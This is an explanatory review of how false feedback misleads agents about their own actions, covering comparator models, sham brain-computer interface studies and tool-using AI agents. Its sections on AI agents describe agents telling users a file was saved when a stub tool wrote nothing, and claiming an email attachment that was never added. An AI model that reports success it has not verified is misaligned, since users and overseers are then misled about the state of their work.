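# Whether false feedback can mislead an agent about its own actions, from imitation brain-computer interfaces to tool-using AI

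## How an agent can tell what its action did

Self-attribution means treating an action or outcome as one's own doing. People do this all day and are mostly right. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up concludes that they turned on the light. People infer the causal link from what they meant to do and what they then observed, because they can't perceive it directly. Psychologists have learned a good deal about this inference by falsifying what people observe. An AI agent, a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools and reading what they return, also has to work out what its actions did, often from a single line of text.

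Suppose an AI agent calls a tool to save a summary of sales figures as a file. The tool is a stub that a programmer wrote for testing and forgot to replace, so it returns "saved" without writing anything to disk. The agent then tells its user that the file is ready. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) mentions such "no-op writes" as a feature of the simulated environments in which developers test agents.

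Separating the command, the execution and the effect helps show what an action did. The command is what the agent ordered, here a call with a file name and some contents. The execution is what the tool carried out, here a function that ran and returned a word. The effect is what changed in the world, which here was nothing. The three can fail to match at any stage. A tool may reject a valid command, another program may overwrite the file a second after it is saved, and a file with the right name may exist because someone else put it there last week.

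An agent has direct access only to its command, because it wrote the tool call and the text stays in its transcript. It may still fail to use that record. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to email the staff handbook to a new employee. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. An agent can learn about execution and effect only through what comes back. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) formalize this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They describe a tool call by four items: the action a, the response r, the state of the world before the call S, and the state after it S′. The agent sees a and r. They call a tool "atomic" if r faithfully encodes the change from S to S′, and point out that many real services do not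 meet this condition. For example, a service can report success after carrying out half of a batch.

The psychology of action makes a similar division. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) separates deciding, moving and bringing about an outcome, and argues that a person can experience control at each level. People have an advantage at the level of movement, because their muscles and joints give them evidence about a movement that does not depend on its outcome. In *The case for the comparator model*, Carruthers (2010) discusses two patients, I.W. and G.L., who lost touch and the sense of limb position after an infection and had to watch their limbs to move them accurately. An AI agent whose only evidence is the tool return is in a somewhat similar position, except that it cannot watch its action either and only reads a message about it.

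### The comparator model

The most common account of how people recognise their own actions is the comparator model, in which whether people attribute an action to themselves depends on how closely its predicted and observed consequences match. The central idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The image slides across the retina both when a person presses gently on the side of an eyeball and when the eye muscles turn the eye, but the scene appears to jump only in the first case. Helmholtz concluded that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the slide and discounts it.

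For a hand moving a computer mouse, the model runs as follows.

1. Command: the brain sends the muscles a signal to move the hand to the right.
2. Efference copy: a copy of that signal stays in the brain.
3. Forward model: a predictive system combines the copy with an estimate of where the hand is now.
4. Predicted observation: the forward model produces an expectation of how the hand will feel and where the cursor will appear.
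5. Actual observation: the eyes, skin, muscles and joints supply their signals.
6. Comparison: the brain sets the prediction against the observation. If they match, the person experiences the movement as their own.

Forward models were introduced for practical reasons that had little to do with the self. Signals from the limbs arrive too late to guide a fast movement, so a controller does better if it can estimate the result in advance. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, looked for evidence that the brain does this. Eight men gripped a handle and moved one hand along a straight line in the dark until they heard a tone, while motors pushed the hand forward, pushed it back or left it alone. Each man then marked where he believed his unseen thumb was. The participants overestimated how far they had moved, and the error grew to about 0.9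 cm over the first second, then slowly shrank. This rise and fall can be reproduced by a Kalman filter, an engineering method that predicts the next state from the command and then corrects the prediction by a weighted share of the sensory error. Estimates built from motor commands alone or sensation alone do not reproduce it. The fit is good evidence for a forward model, though Wolpert and colleagues had to set one parameter, the effect of force on the estimate, above its true value to get any overestimation.

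That experiment was about locating a hand, and nobody asked the participants whether they felt in control. In 2000, Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed that the same mechanism underlies awareness of action and its disorders. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) applies this proposal to patients with schizophrenia who report that an outside force moves their limbs. Such a patient intends the movement and notices that it happened but, on this account, is unaware of the limb's predicted position, so the movement seems to start by itself.

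The comparison can be written as a subtraction:

e = o − f(s, u)

Here u is the command, s is the agent's estimate of the current state (where the hand is, what is on the screen), and f is the forward model, so f(s, u) is the predicted observation. The observation that actually arrives is o, and e is the prediction error. The agent attributes the outcome to itself when the size of e stays below some threshold θ:

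|e| < θ

The subtraction is a simpler notation for the "sensory error" of Wolpert and colleagues. The threshold θ comes from the later theory of agency. In Carruthers's strict version, the sense of agency arises only if prediction and observation are identical, without the tolerance that θ allows. Some tolerance seems unavoidable because senses are noisy and predictions are rough, and Blakemore and colleagues wrote in 2002 that its exact size was unknown. When the observation is text, as it is for most AI agents, the minus sign has to stand for some measure of difference in meaning, since "saved" and "file written successfully" should count as the same result.

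Frith and his colleagues meant the model for bodily movement, but researchers now routinely apply it to events outside the body as well, such as a tone that follows a key press. This extension remains in dispute. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) caution in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* that experiments have given mixed results on whether efference copies contribute to predictions of such events. The dispute matters for software agents because everything they bring about is external in this sense. The model can still describe a software agent's task, but evidence about bodily movement does not automatically apply to software.

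### What a match can prove

Suppose a person moves a mouse to send the cursor 10 cm to the right. The forward model predicts 10 cm and the cursor travels 9.7 cm, so e is −0.3 cm. That is within a tolerance of 1 cm, and the person takes the movement as their own. Now suppose the mouse is unplugged and the person makes the same movement, while a recording happens to show the cursor travelling 9.7 cm at the same moment. The command, prediction and observation are unchanged, so e is again −0.3 cm and the person again takes the movement as their own. The formula has no term for the source of o, so any source that supplies the predicted observation will pass the test, whether or not the person's action caused it.

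After an amputation, many people still feel the missing limb, and some feel it as immobile. In one treatment, such a patient tries to move the missing hand while a mirror shows the reflection of the intact hand in its place. Blakemore and colleagues report that most patients quickly come to perceive that they can move the phantom again, even though the movement they see is that of the intact hand. They also suggest that the false image retrains the forward model, so that commands to the missing hand again generate a prediction of movement. If so, false feedback can both match the brain's current prediction and alter the prediction used to judge later feedback. Experimenters have also used false feedback with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn measured brain activity into control of a cursor or a machine, and found that volunteers can feel in control of a BCI that is not connected.

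An agent can also conclude that an action failed when it succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of a payment that goes through while its confirmation gets lost. An agent that expects the confirmation and doesn't receive it concludes that it has not paid, and pays again.

None of this makes matching a foolish test. How much a match proves depends on how often the predicted observation would turn up anyway, and one can express that as a ratio:

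P(match | the action caused the outcome) / P(match | it did not)

When an agent's hand traces a particular curve at a particular moment, hardly anything else would produce the same sight and sensations. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this feedback is if the agent made the movement with how probable it is otherwise, is therefore very large, and the agent can safely infer that it made the movement. A save tool's reply is much weaker evidence. The agent expects the word "saved", but a stub that saves nothing also returns "saved" every time. If a broken tool is as likely as a working one to return that word, the ratio is one, and the reply should not change the agent's confidence that the file exists.

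### Feeling in control and judging that one was

The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling an action and its consequences. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) follows the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and colleagues in dividing it into a feeling and a judgement, which can conflict. The feeling of agency is a background experience that accompanies deliberate action, and people tend to notice it mainly when something goes wrong. The judgement of agency comes afterwards, when a person considers what happened and assigns responsibility. Someone who presses the "close door" button in a lift and sees the doors shut may feel that they closed them. If they then remember a notice that the button is out of order, they will judge that they did not, but they may well still feel that they did.

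Researchers usually measure the judgement of agency by asking participants to rate how much control they had, or to say whether they or someone else produced an event. These answers are easy to interpret but open to reflection and guesswork. To measure the feeling of agency, many laboratories use a distortion of perceived time. A participant watches a fast clock hand and presses a key, a tone sounds a quarter of a second later, and the participant reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People tend to place the press too late and the tone too early, as if the interval had shrunk. Researchers disagree about whether this shrinkage measures agency. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, treats it as a reliable measure, but Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*,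 found no more shrinkage after voluntary movements than after passive ones. Ratings and time estimates often fail to correlate, as Kong's 2026 review notes, so a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

The comparison can also affect what people feel even when they report no mismatch. In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, participants used the left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm stroke the right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, although none of the participants noticed a delay. This is what one would expect if the brain cancels only the sensations it has predicted.

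### The loop of a tool-using AI agent

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task and a description of the available tools, then writes a call, which is text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call and adds the tool's reply, called the tool return, to the transcript. The model then reads the transcript and writes either another call or a final answer. Mansoor and colleagues trace this design to ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written reasoning and action.

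Some parts of the comparator model have obvious counterparts in a tool-using agent. The call is the command u, the transcript keeps a copy of it, and the tool return is the observation o. The counterparts of f and the subtraction are harder to find. A language model can form an expectation of what a tool will return, but the basic loop does not require it to form one before the return arrives. The loop also has no separate step that compares the expectation with the return, so any comparison happens while the model reads.

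The form of a failure therefore matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled failures, such as a time-out or an error code, from unsignalled ones, in which the call appears to succeed but returns empty, truncated or corrupt contents. A signalled failure differs plainly from what a caller would expect, while an unsignalled one may differ only in details that the agent had no particular reason to predict.

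People and AI agents can be compared by function without assuming that the AI has experiences. Both can issue a command, receive an observation and conclude what the command did, and both can be wrong because the observation was the one they expected. An AI agent's self-attribution consists of what it reports and does next. An agent that writes "I have saved the file" and starts on the next task has attributed the effect to itself.

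### Spoofed, delayed and decoupled feedback

Feedback can mislead by being false, by being late, or by having no connection with the action.

Spoofed feedback has false content. For example, a search tool might return a page in which someone has changed the date of a treaty, and the agent then puts the wrong year in its answer. The term also covers false content caused by a bug. Researchers sometimes corrupt a tool's output and count how often the false content reaches the final answer, as in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026).

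Feedback can arrive too late to show an agent whether its action worked. Large databases often keep several copies of a record and update them one after another. An agent that changes a customer's status to "active" and checks immediately may read a copy that has not been updated yet, see the old status, and conclude that the change failed.

Decoupled feedback would have been the same whatever the agent did. For example, an agent might turn up the heating in an office and read the temperature from a display that is replaying yesterday's log. The display shows 21 degrees, which may even be correct, but it would have shown the same figure if the agent had turned the heating down or done nothing. A person using the disconnected BCI is in the same situation.

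A fault can fall under more than one of these headings. The stub's "saved" is spoofed, since no file exists, and also decoupled, since the stub would return the same reply to any call. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. An agent can detect the false "saved" by checking the disk, and if it read a stale customer record, it can get the current one by reading again a minute later. But the agent controlling the heating can't tell from an accurate reading of 21 degrees whether its command had any effect. It would have to change the setting and see whether the temperature followed.

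## Feeling in control of a brain-computer interface that is not connected

A BCI is well suited to studying false feedback because it removes most of the evidence that muscles and joints provide about an ordinary movement. In the common kind, the user wears a cap of electrodes that picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The user imagines a movement, and if software finds the pattern that such imagery produces in the signal, it moves a cursor or an artificial hand. The user's body stays still, so only the cursor or hand shows whether the command worked. Working BCIs also respond slowly and misinterpret the signal fairly often. An experimenter can therefore unplug the cap and play prearranged movements, and the user will see little difference from a working device.

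### The third hand

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, used such an imitation BCI to test whether people can come to feel that an extra hand is their own. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 40 sat at a table with both hands in view and a realistically sized virtual left hand projected between them, palm up. The experimenters told them that the EEG cap would let a computer recognise the brain signals for imagining the hand closing, and that the virtual hand would close whenever the computer classified those signals correctly. In fact the cap was not connected, and the virtual hand closed at random on 80% of the cues.

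Each participant completed 12 blocks of 20 trials. In the ten middle blocks, participants followed cues, given in random order, to clench their real left hand, clench their real right hand, or try to picture the virtual hand closing. The virtual hand was cued in 100 of these 200 trials and closed in about 80 of them. On a fifth of the real-hand trials, the cue meant "keep still" instead, so all three hands moved in the same proportion of their trials. The first and last blocks contained only cues for the virtual hand. The experimenters told participants that they had no control over it in these blocks, but participants still had to picture it closing at every cue.

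Afterwards the participants rated a list of statements on a seven-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The median answer was one step below the strongest agreement, both for the two statements about controlling the virtual hand and for the two about the hand being their own. Of the 36 participants, 29 agreed to some degree that they had controlled the hand through the BCI, although they had no influence on it. The other seven gave a neutral or negative answer, and Bashford and Mehring suggest that some participants may have realised that the hand did not depend on them.

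The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when a fright makes people sweat. At the end of blocks 1, 3, 11 and 12, the participants heard a cracking sound and saw the virtual hand with broken fingers. Researchers commonly take a strong response to such a threat as a sign that the person treats the hand as part of their body, so the response measures ownership and bears on control only indirectly. It was weak in block 1, clearly stronger in block 3, stronger still in block 11, and weak again in block 12.

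People who reported more control through the BCI also reported more ownership (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.73 for the two ownership statements), and no participant reported one feeling without the other. This does not show that control produces ownership. Seventeen of the participants also took part in a version in which an experimenter brushed a rubber hand and their real right hand in time with each other, while both real hands stayed in view. They tended to agree that the rubber hand was theirs and to disagree that they controlled it, so ownership can arise without control. Ownership may also increase the feeling of control. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) gave 22 people a working BCI that closed either a lifelike virtual hand or a pair of blocks. The hand produced much more ownership, and ownership increased the sense of agency after allowing for how well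 the BCI performed.

### What the belief in a working link changed

The first and last blocks are the most informative part of the experiment. Participants pictured the hand closing and watched it close, just as in the middle blocks, but they did not believe that the cap linked them to the hand, and their skin response to the threat was much weaker. The order of the blocks helps rule out two other explanations. The response rose while participants believed in the link and dropped as soon as they learned that there was none. If they had simply grown used to the threat, it would have fallen steadily, and if they had slowly warmed to the virtual hand, it would have been highest at the end.

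Bashford and Mehring conclude that the illusion depended on participants' belief that they were in control, not on the imagery. This is the most natural reading, but the blocks also differed in other ways. Only the middle blocks mixed the virtual hand with clenches of the real hands. Participants may also have put less effort into imagining when they knew the device was off, and nobody could check this because the cap was disconnected.

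The evidence about control itself is weaker, because the participants filled in the questionnaire only once, after the whole session. To get ratings without the belief that the BCI worked, the experimenters asked eight participants to return on another day, repeat only the first and last blocks, and answer the questions again. None of the eight reported the illusion. The difference in the rating of control through the BCI has a p-value of 0.0078, the smallest the statistical test can give with eight people, so all eight had rated their control higher when they believed that the BCI worked. Although the effect was consistent, the group was very small.

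Participants can also give the ratings they think the experimenters expect. A person who has spent an hour or so "controlling" a hand for a scientist can easily guess that they are expected to report control, and a person who knows the device is off can guess that they are expected to deny it. The participants did not agree with everything, since they strongly rejected statements that their real hands had come to feel less like their own. But the experimenters had never suggested that this would happen, whereas they had said at length that the cap worked. The skin response followed the same pattern as the ratings, which matters because it is harder to fake, although it measures something other than control.

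Another limitation is that the hand closed on 80% of cues for every participant. Bashford and Mehring ask whether the illusion would persist if the hand closed on only 20%, but they did not test this.

### Contingency

To find out whether an action influences an outcome, one has to know how often the outcome follows the action and how often it happens anyway. Contingency is the difference between these two rates:

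ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A working light switch in a dark room turns the light on every time someone presses it and the light never comes on otherwise, so ΔP = 1 − 0 = 1. In the third-hand experiment, the action is picturing the hand closing, and the outcome is that it closes. The hand closed on 80% of cues when participants pictured it closing, and it would have closed just as often if they hadn't, because the computer did not use their brain activity. So ΔP = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and the participants had no control.

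The participants could not have worked this out from what they saw. Over 100 cues for the virtual hand, someone who follows the instructions collects roughly these observations:

| After a cue for the virtual hand | Hand closes | Hand stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pictures it closing | 80 | 20 |
| Participant does not | none | none |

The bottom row is empty, so the participant has no estimate of the second rate. Suppose a working BCI closed the hand on 80% of cues when the user pictured it closing and on 10% when the user did not. Its contingency would be 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is substantial control. A participant who pictured the hand closing on every cue, as instructed, would see the same 80 successes and 20 failures as with the disconnected cap.

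The bottom row should contain only trials in which the cue to imagine appeared but the participant did not imagine. The cue both prompted the imagery and set off the computer's random choice, so keeping the cue and leaving out the imagery separates their effects. The tests under "Testing whether an action caused the outcome" are based on this comparison. The virtual hand also lay still in the five-second pauses between trials and whenever a cue called for a real hand. A participant could easily count these moments as "no action", arrive at 0.80 − 0 = 0.80, and feel confirmed in the belief that the imagery worked.

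*Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (van Acken, 2012) describes a pilot in which six students tried to get a virtual hand to gesture through a disconnected BCI. One began to have slight doubts after almost dozing off, because the hand seemed to perform just as well. Four of the six still believed at the end that they had controlled it. Another said, after learning of the deception, that they had seen through it halfway through the first session. Van Acken doubted this because the student had rated their control in that session at five out of seven.

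### When success is frequent

People who can't observe the second rate may judge their control by the first, which is how often they get what they want. The illusion of control is the mistaken belief that one influences a chance outcome, and frequent success encourages it. Bashford and Mehring connect their result with earlier findings that success can make people feel in control whether or not they had any influence.

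Fard and Grosse-Wentrup (2014), in *The Influence of Decoding Accuracy on Perceived Control*, studied this with a simulated BCI whose level of control they could set exactly. Twenty people pressed a left or right key to move a ball one step at a time towards a target. Each step came three seconds after the key press, to imitate the delay of a BCI. The ball moved in the chosen direction with probability p, which was fixed within each trial and ranged from 0.5 to 1 across trials. A trial ended when the ball reached the target or after two minutes. The participant then said whether their actions had seemed to have at least some influence on the ball.

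Here the contingency follows directly from p. Pressing "right" moves the ball right with probability p, and pressing "left" moves it right with probability 1 − p, so the choice of key makes a difference of

ΔP = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.5, ΔP is zero, but the participants still reported some influence on about 18% of these trials. They said yes more often than no once p passed 0.65, where ΔP is 0.30. Their judgements broadly followed their real influence, but above p = 0.75, where ΔP is 0.50, more control made little further difference to their answers.

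The judgements also depended heavily on whether the ball reached the target. Participants who reached it often reported influence even when p was low, while those who ran out of time rarely did, even at p = 0.8. Those who succeeded at a low p had good reason to report influence, because the ball had to take at least 11 more steps towards the target than away from it, so they had, by luck, just seen it follow the key more often than not. Those who ran out of time at p = 0.8 had less reason to report none, because someone whose ball follows the key four times out of five has a good deal of influence, whether or not they finish in time.

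The ball at p = 0.5 can be roughly compared with the virtual third hand, because contingency was zero for both. The hand did what people wanted on 80% of cues, and 29 of 36 people reported control. The ball went the way people wanted on half of its steps, and they reported influence on about one trial in five. This pattern fits the idea that people judge control largely by success, but the tasks and questions were different, so other things may have contributed.

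Some designers of BCI games for stroke rehabilitation add false successes to keep patients from giving up. In an experiment that Ziadeh and colleagues review, people using a BCI to move a robot's hands rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 with a genuine success rate of 80%, and at 4.6 when false successes brought the rate up to 90%. In another experiment in the same review, false successes improved the performance of people who had been doing badly but worsened the performance of people who had been doing well.

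Success rate is not the only influence on perceived control. Hougaard, Rossau and colleagues (2021), in *Who Willed It?*, mixed fabricated input into games for stroke rehabilitation and found that the number of attempts people made affected their perceived control more than the ratio of good to bad outcomes. Ziadeh and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a virtual hand closed continuously, without delay, while the user imagined the movement, and the sense of agency did not depend on how often the attempt succeeded. A high success rate therefore seems to matter most when feedback is a single yes or no after each attempt, as it was with the third hand.

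### Other disconnected interfaces

In most studies of false BCI feedback, people report some control. Few experiments can show whether they report less control than they would with a working device.

In *Mind control?*, Lynn, Berger and colleagues (2010) asked participants to move a line on a computer screen with a phony BCI while a program controlled the line. Participants reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it moved rarely. This is more surprising than if they had only overestimated their influence on the line. Lynn and colleagues call the effect an illusion of intending, but it may not always have been an illusion. A person who sees the line move has a reason to keep trying, and so may form more intentions. As van Acken points out, the experimenters recorded no brain activity, so they could not tell whether or when participants were trying.

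*BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency* (Vlek, van Acken and colleagues, 2014) reports two pilots, one of them van Acken's. In van Acken's pilot, participants heard "thumbs up" or "okay" and imagined moving their left or right hand up and down. On 90% of trials, the virtual hand then made the gesture they had heard, and on the rest it made the other gesture. With 2.5 seconds between the instruction and the gesture, the average rating of control and conscious will was 5.0 out of 7. In the second pilot, with eight people and two virtual hands, the average ratings were 4.2 when the hands made the movement the participant had imagined and 3.7 when they made an unrelated gesture, a difference that could easily be chance. All three averages are near or above the middle of the scale, so false feedback did produce a judgement of control. Neither pilot included a working BCI, so we can't tell from them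 whether this judgement was weaker than it would be with a real one.

The virtual hand in the pilot was programmed to make the wrong gesture sometimes, and when it did, participants tended to blame themselves. One remarked, "I think I did something wrong a few times." Users can therefore keep believing they control the hand despite contrary evidence, because they expect to make mistakes and can put each failure down to one.

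*Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* (Braun, Emkes and colleagues, 2016) compared sham feedback with feedback from a working device, a comparison the pilots lacked. The analysis included 21 participants, who sat beside a robotic right hand with their own right hand hidden under a box. They imagined closing and opening their hand, and the robotic hand made the same movements when software detected the imagery. In the sham block, the robotic hand replayed its movements from the participant's own earlier block with real feedback. The average rating of agency, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 1.59 with real feedback and 0.78 with sham, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). When the experimenters later revealed that one block had been a sham, 14 of the 21 participants identified it, which is also not clearly better than guessing.

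This near-equality is less surprising given how little control the real feedback gave people. To keep participants motivated, the robotic hand moved after five seconds even if the software had not detected any imagery. Imagining the movement therefore affected only how soon the hand moved. To notice the sham, participants would have had to sense that the delays no longer depended on how well they imagined the movement. The sham block always came after the real one, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the lower rating.

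Some researchers now use this deception as a routine tool. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) first trained 30 people to use a working BCI and let them confirm that they could control it. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the trials secretly used sham control, and the rest used real control only to keep the participants convinced. The researchers wanted to learn why ratings of agency vary even when decoding quality stays the same, and their main analysis did not test whether sham control felt weaker than real control. Disconnected BCIs also serve as the placebo in clinical trials. For the control group in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interface training for upper-limb rehabilitation after subacute stroke*, the researchers disabled the Bluetooth link from the EEG equipment and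 had a robotic brace move the patient's arm by a fixed program, so that these patients would have the same expectations as the treated group.

### What the third hand means for the comparator model

Bashford and Mehring designed their experiment to study the ownership of an extra limb, not to test the comparator model. A test of the model would vary how closely the observed movement matched the predicted one and collect a rating after each movement. They used a single success rate and asked about control once, at the end, so nobody knows whether the participants felt in control on trials when the hand closed and lost that feeling when it stayed open, as the model implies.

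Still, the main result is consistent with the model. A random process that supplies the expected movement four times out of five will pass the test |e| < θ about as often, so it should give people a sense of agency much of the time. Other theories predict the same, so the result is only weak support for the model.

The blocks in which participants knew that they had no control are harder for the model to explain. Participants pictured the hand closing and then saw it close, so expectation and observation matched as well as before. If any such match were enough to produce a feeling of control, knowing that they had no control should have made no difference. A defender of the model can reply that only predictions made from the command count. Someone who knows that the BCI is off still expects the hand to close, because the cue has appeared, but no longer expects the imagery to close it. On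 this view, the belief changes the forward model f before any comparison takes place. The experiment cannot show whether this is right, because it did not measure what participants predicted.

It is also unclear whether there was a motor command to copy. Van Acken points out that in the pilot with the gestures, if imagining one's own hand moving up and down produces an efference copy, that copy should predict the feel of one's own hand, not the sight of another hand making an "okay" sign. The two would match only if the participants had already learned the connection so well that it worked without reflection. Van Acken concludes that the comparator model can account for the ratings only in part. The third hand partly avoids this problem, since the participants pictured the same movement that they then saw. But Bashford and Mehring asked them to imagine seeing the hand close rather than feeling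 it close, because imagining the feeling might have interfered with the movements of their real hands. Picturing the movement gives the brain something to compare with the screen, but it may not involve a motor command.

An older account by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, which van Acken also applies to the pilot, does not rely on efference copies. They proposed that people take themselves to have caused an event when they think of it shortly beforehand, the thought fits the event, and no other cause is apparent. All three conditions held while the participants believed the BCI was working. Once they learned it was off, the third no longer held, because the computer was now the obvious cause of the movement. This is a simple explanation for the drop in reported control. However, van Acken notes that the account does not specify how the conditions combine, so it can't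 predict how strong the sense of agency will be.

The experiment by Bertoni and colleagues gives some reason to think that such reasoning does not fully explain the feeling of control. In the sham trials, the hand's movement did not depend on the participant's brain activity, but ratings of agency still varied with the timing of a brain rhythm over motor areas in the half-second before the hand moved. Participants could not see this rhythm and it had no effect on the hand, so they could not have used it as evidence in a conscious inference. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm affects how motor areas send their predictions to sensory areas, which would fit the comparator model. They also note that their evidence is correlational, and that showing a causal role would require directly manipulating the rhythm.

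## How much mismatch people tolerate, and why

An imitation BCI can give people a feeling of control, but measuring how far feedback can depart from what they intended before that feeling fades requires a working BCI whose feedback can be altered by known amounts. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) delayed, reversed and randomised the feedback from a working BCI, and asked users after every attempt whether they had felt in control.

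### Late, reversed and random cursors

Eight people took part in a first experiment and seven others in a second. They wore an EEG cap and sat with their hands out of sight under a table. On each trial, an arrow told them to imagine clasping either the left or the right hand. Software read the direction from brain rhythms over the motor areas and moved a cursor that way, and the participant had up to six seconds to bring it to the screen edge the arrow had indicated. To go on to the main experiment, participants had to say during practice that they felt able to steer, and the software had to read the correct direction more than 75% of the time. They typically reached the edge in a little over three seconds. A simulated cursor moving at random never reached it in 10,000 attempts, so the participants were really controlling the cursor.

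In both experiments, the cursor sometimes lagged behind the participant's brain activity by up to 3.75 seconds. In half of the main trials of the first experiment, it also moved the wrong way, so that imagining the left hand sent it right. On some additional trials in both experiments, it followed a random path unrelated to the brain signal. Participants had to keep imagining the cued hand whatever the cursor did, then answer yes or no to a statement that they had felt as if they were controlling it.

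When the cursor moved in the normal direction with no added delay, participants said yes on 84% of trials. With a delay of 3.75 seconds, they still said yes on 58%. Reversing the direction reduced this much further, to between 20% and 34%, and the length of the delay then made no significant difference. With the random cursor, participants said yes on 39% of trials on average, but they differed widely (the standard deviation was 27 percentage points). The second experiment tested shorter delays, from 0.25 to 1 second, and found no measurable effect on felt control, although with seven participants a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

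### The cursor predicted the answers

Two quantities describe each trial. One is the share of the time that the software read the cued direction from the participant's brain, which measures how well the participant was doing. The other is the share of the time that the cursor moved in the cued direction. The two are the same on an unaltered trial, but they differ when the cursor's movement is reversed or random.

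Participants' answers depended on how the cursor moved. On unaltered trials, they were as likely to say yes as no when the cursor moved in the direction the arrow had pointed about 62% of the time. This threshold was 67 to 68% on reversed trials and 65% on random ones, and Evans and colleagues found no significant difference between the unaltered and reversed trials. In the first experiment, the software read the correct direction about 77% of the time, so a reversed cursor usually moved in the arrow's direction only about 23% of the time, far below the threshold.

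Suppose a participant has a bad trial, and the software reads "left" only 30% of the time when the arrow points left. An unaltered cursor then moves left 30% of the time, and the participant will probably deny having controlled it. If the cursor is reversed, so that it always moves opposite to the software's reading, it moves left 70% of the time. That is just above the crossover, so the participant is slightly more likely to claim control than to deny it. Distortion can therefore increase the feeling of control when it corrects a poor performance.

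Delay may work in much the same way. The arrow appeared 1.25 seconds before the cursor, so with a delay of 3.75 seconds, the cursor followed brain activity from before the arrow for its first 2.5 seconds, when the participant did not yet know which way to go. The crossover for these trials was again 62%, as expected if a long delay reduces felt control mainly by sending the cursor the wrong way for part of the trial.

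Evans and colleagues then tested whether the accuracy of the decoded brain activity helped predict the answers after accounting for the cursor's direction. It explained 0.07% of the variance that the cursor's direction had left unexplained.

This figure is compatible with brain activity affecting felt control, since brain activity moved the cursor on unaltered trials. Decoding accuracy also varied too little to explain much, because everyone had passed the 75% test and performed about equally well in all conditions. In addition, the software reads only a noisy trace of what the person is trying to do, so it can keep misreading someone who is steadily trying to clasp the left hand. If a forward model makes its prediction from the attempt, it predicts "left" for the whole trial, and the time the cursor spends moving left directly measures how well prediction and observation match. The result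 therefore counts against the idea that people compare the screen with the particular rhythms the software was reading. It leaves open whether they compare the screen with a prediction or simply with the direction they had in mind.

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, found a link between decoding accuracy and felt control. Participants made a robotic hand press a key by imagining a hand movement at a moment they chose, then rated from 0 to 10 how much the robotic hand had moved by their own will. Nobody told them how accurately the software had classified their brain activity during training, but people with higher accuracy scores reported more control. The standardised coefficient was 0.44 among the 27 people in the first study, so accuracy explained about 19% of the variation in their ratings. In a second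 study with new participants, the coefficient was 0.30, or about 9% of the variation.

The two findings are compatible. Caspar and colleagues deliberately kept participants whose brain signals the software could barely classify, so accuracy varied much more from person to person. They also never made the robotic hand behave better or worse than the decoding warranted. With a good decoder, the hand moves when the user wants it to and otherwise keeps still, and the user can see this without any inner access to the decoder's accuracy. Their result shows that people can tell roughly how controllable a BCI is, and they may well do so by watching the hand.

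### Why a second can pass unnoticed

Earlier work cited by Evans and colleagues found that delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can reduce the sense of agency for ordinary bodily actions. David, Skoruppa and colleagues (2016) tested delays of up to 600 milliseconds in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*. Fifteen people wore a motion-sensing glove and tapped with a hidden index finger while a virtual hand on a screen copied the tap. Each tap produced a click or changed the colour of a virtual button. On some trials the virtual hand lagged behind, and on others the click or colour change came late. Participants then said whether the action had been their own or another person's.

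Participants claimed fewer actions as their own as the delay grew, and their claims fell faster when the outcome was late than when the hand's movement was late. David and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because distorting the cursor's movement in a computer game had reduced players' sense of control more than making their hits fail. They suggest that the results may differ because the kinds of distortion differed. There seems to be no simple rule about whether errors in the movement or in its outcome matter more.

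BCI users might fail to notice a delay that would be obvious with a finger tap, for several reasons. A tap has a sharp beginning, which the skin and joints register precisely. In the cursor task, people imagined the same clasp for seconds at a time, and a late copy of a steady signal looks much like the original. The cursor's movement also depended on an average over the last second of brain activity, so it already trailed the participant by roughly half a second, and everybody had learned to steer it with that lag.

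The comparator model can accommodate a learned lag. If feedback normally arrives after a time d, the prediction error at time t becomes

e(t) = o(t) − f(s(t − d), u(t − d))

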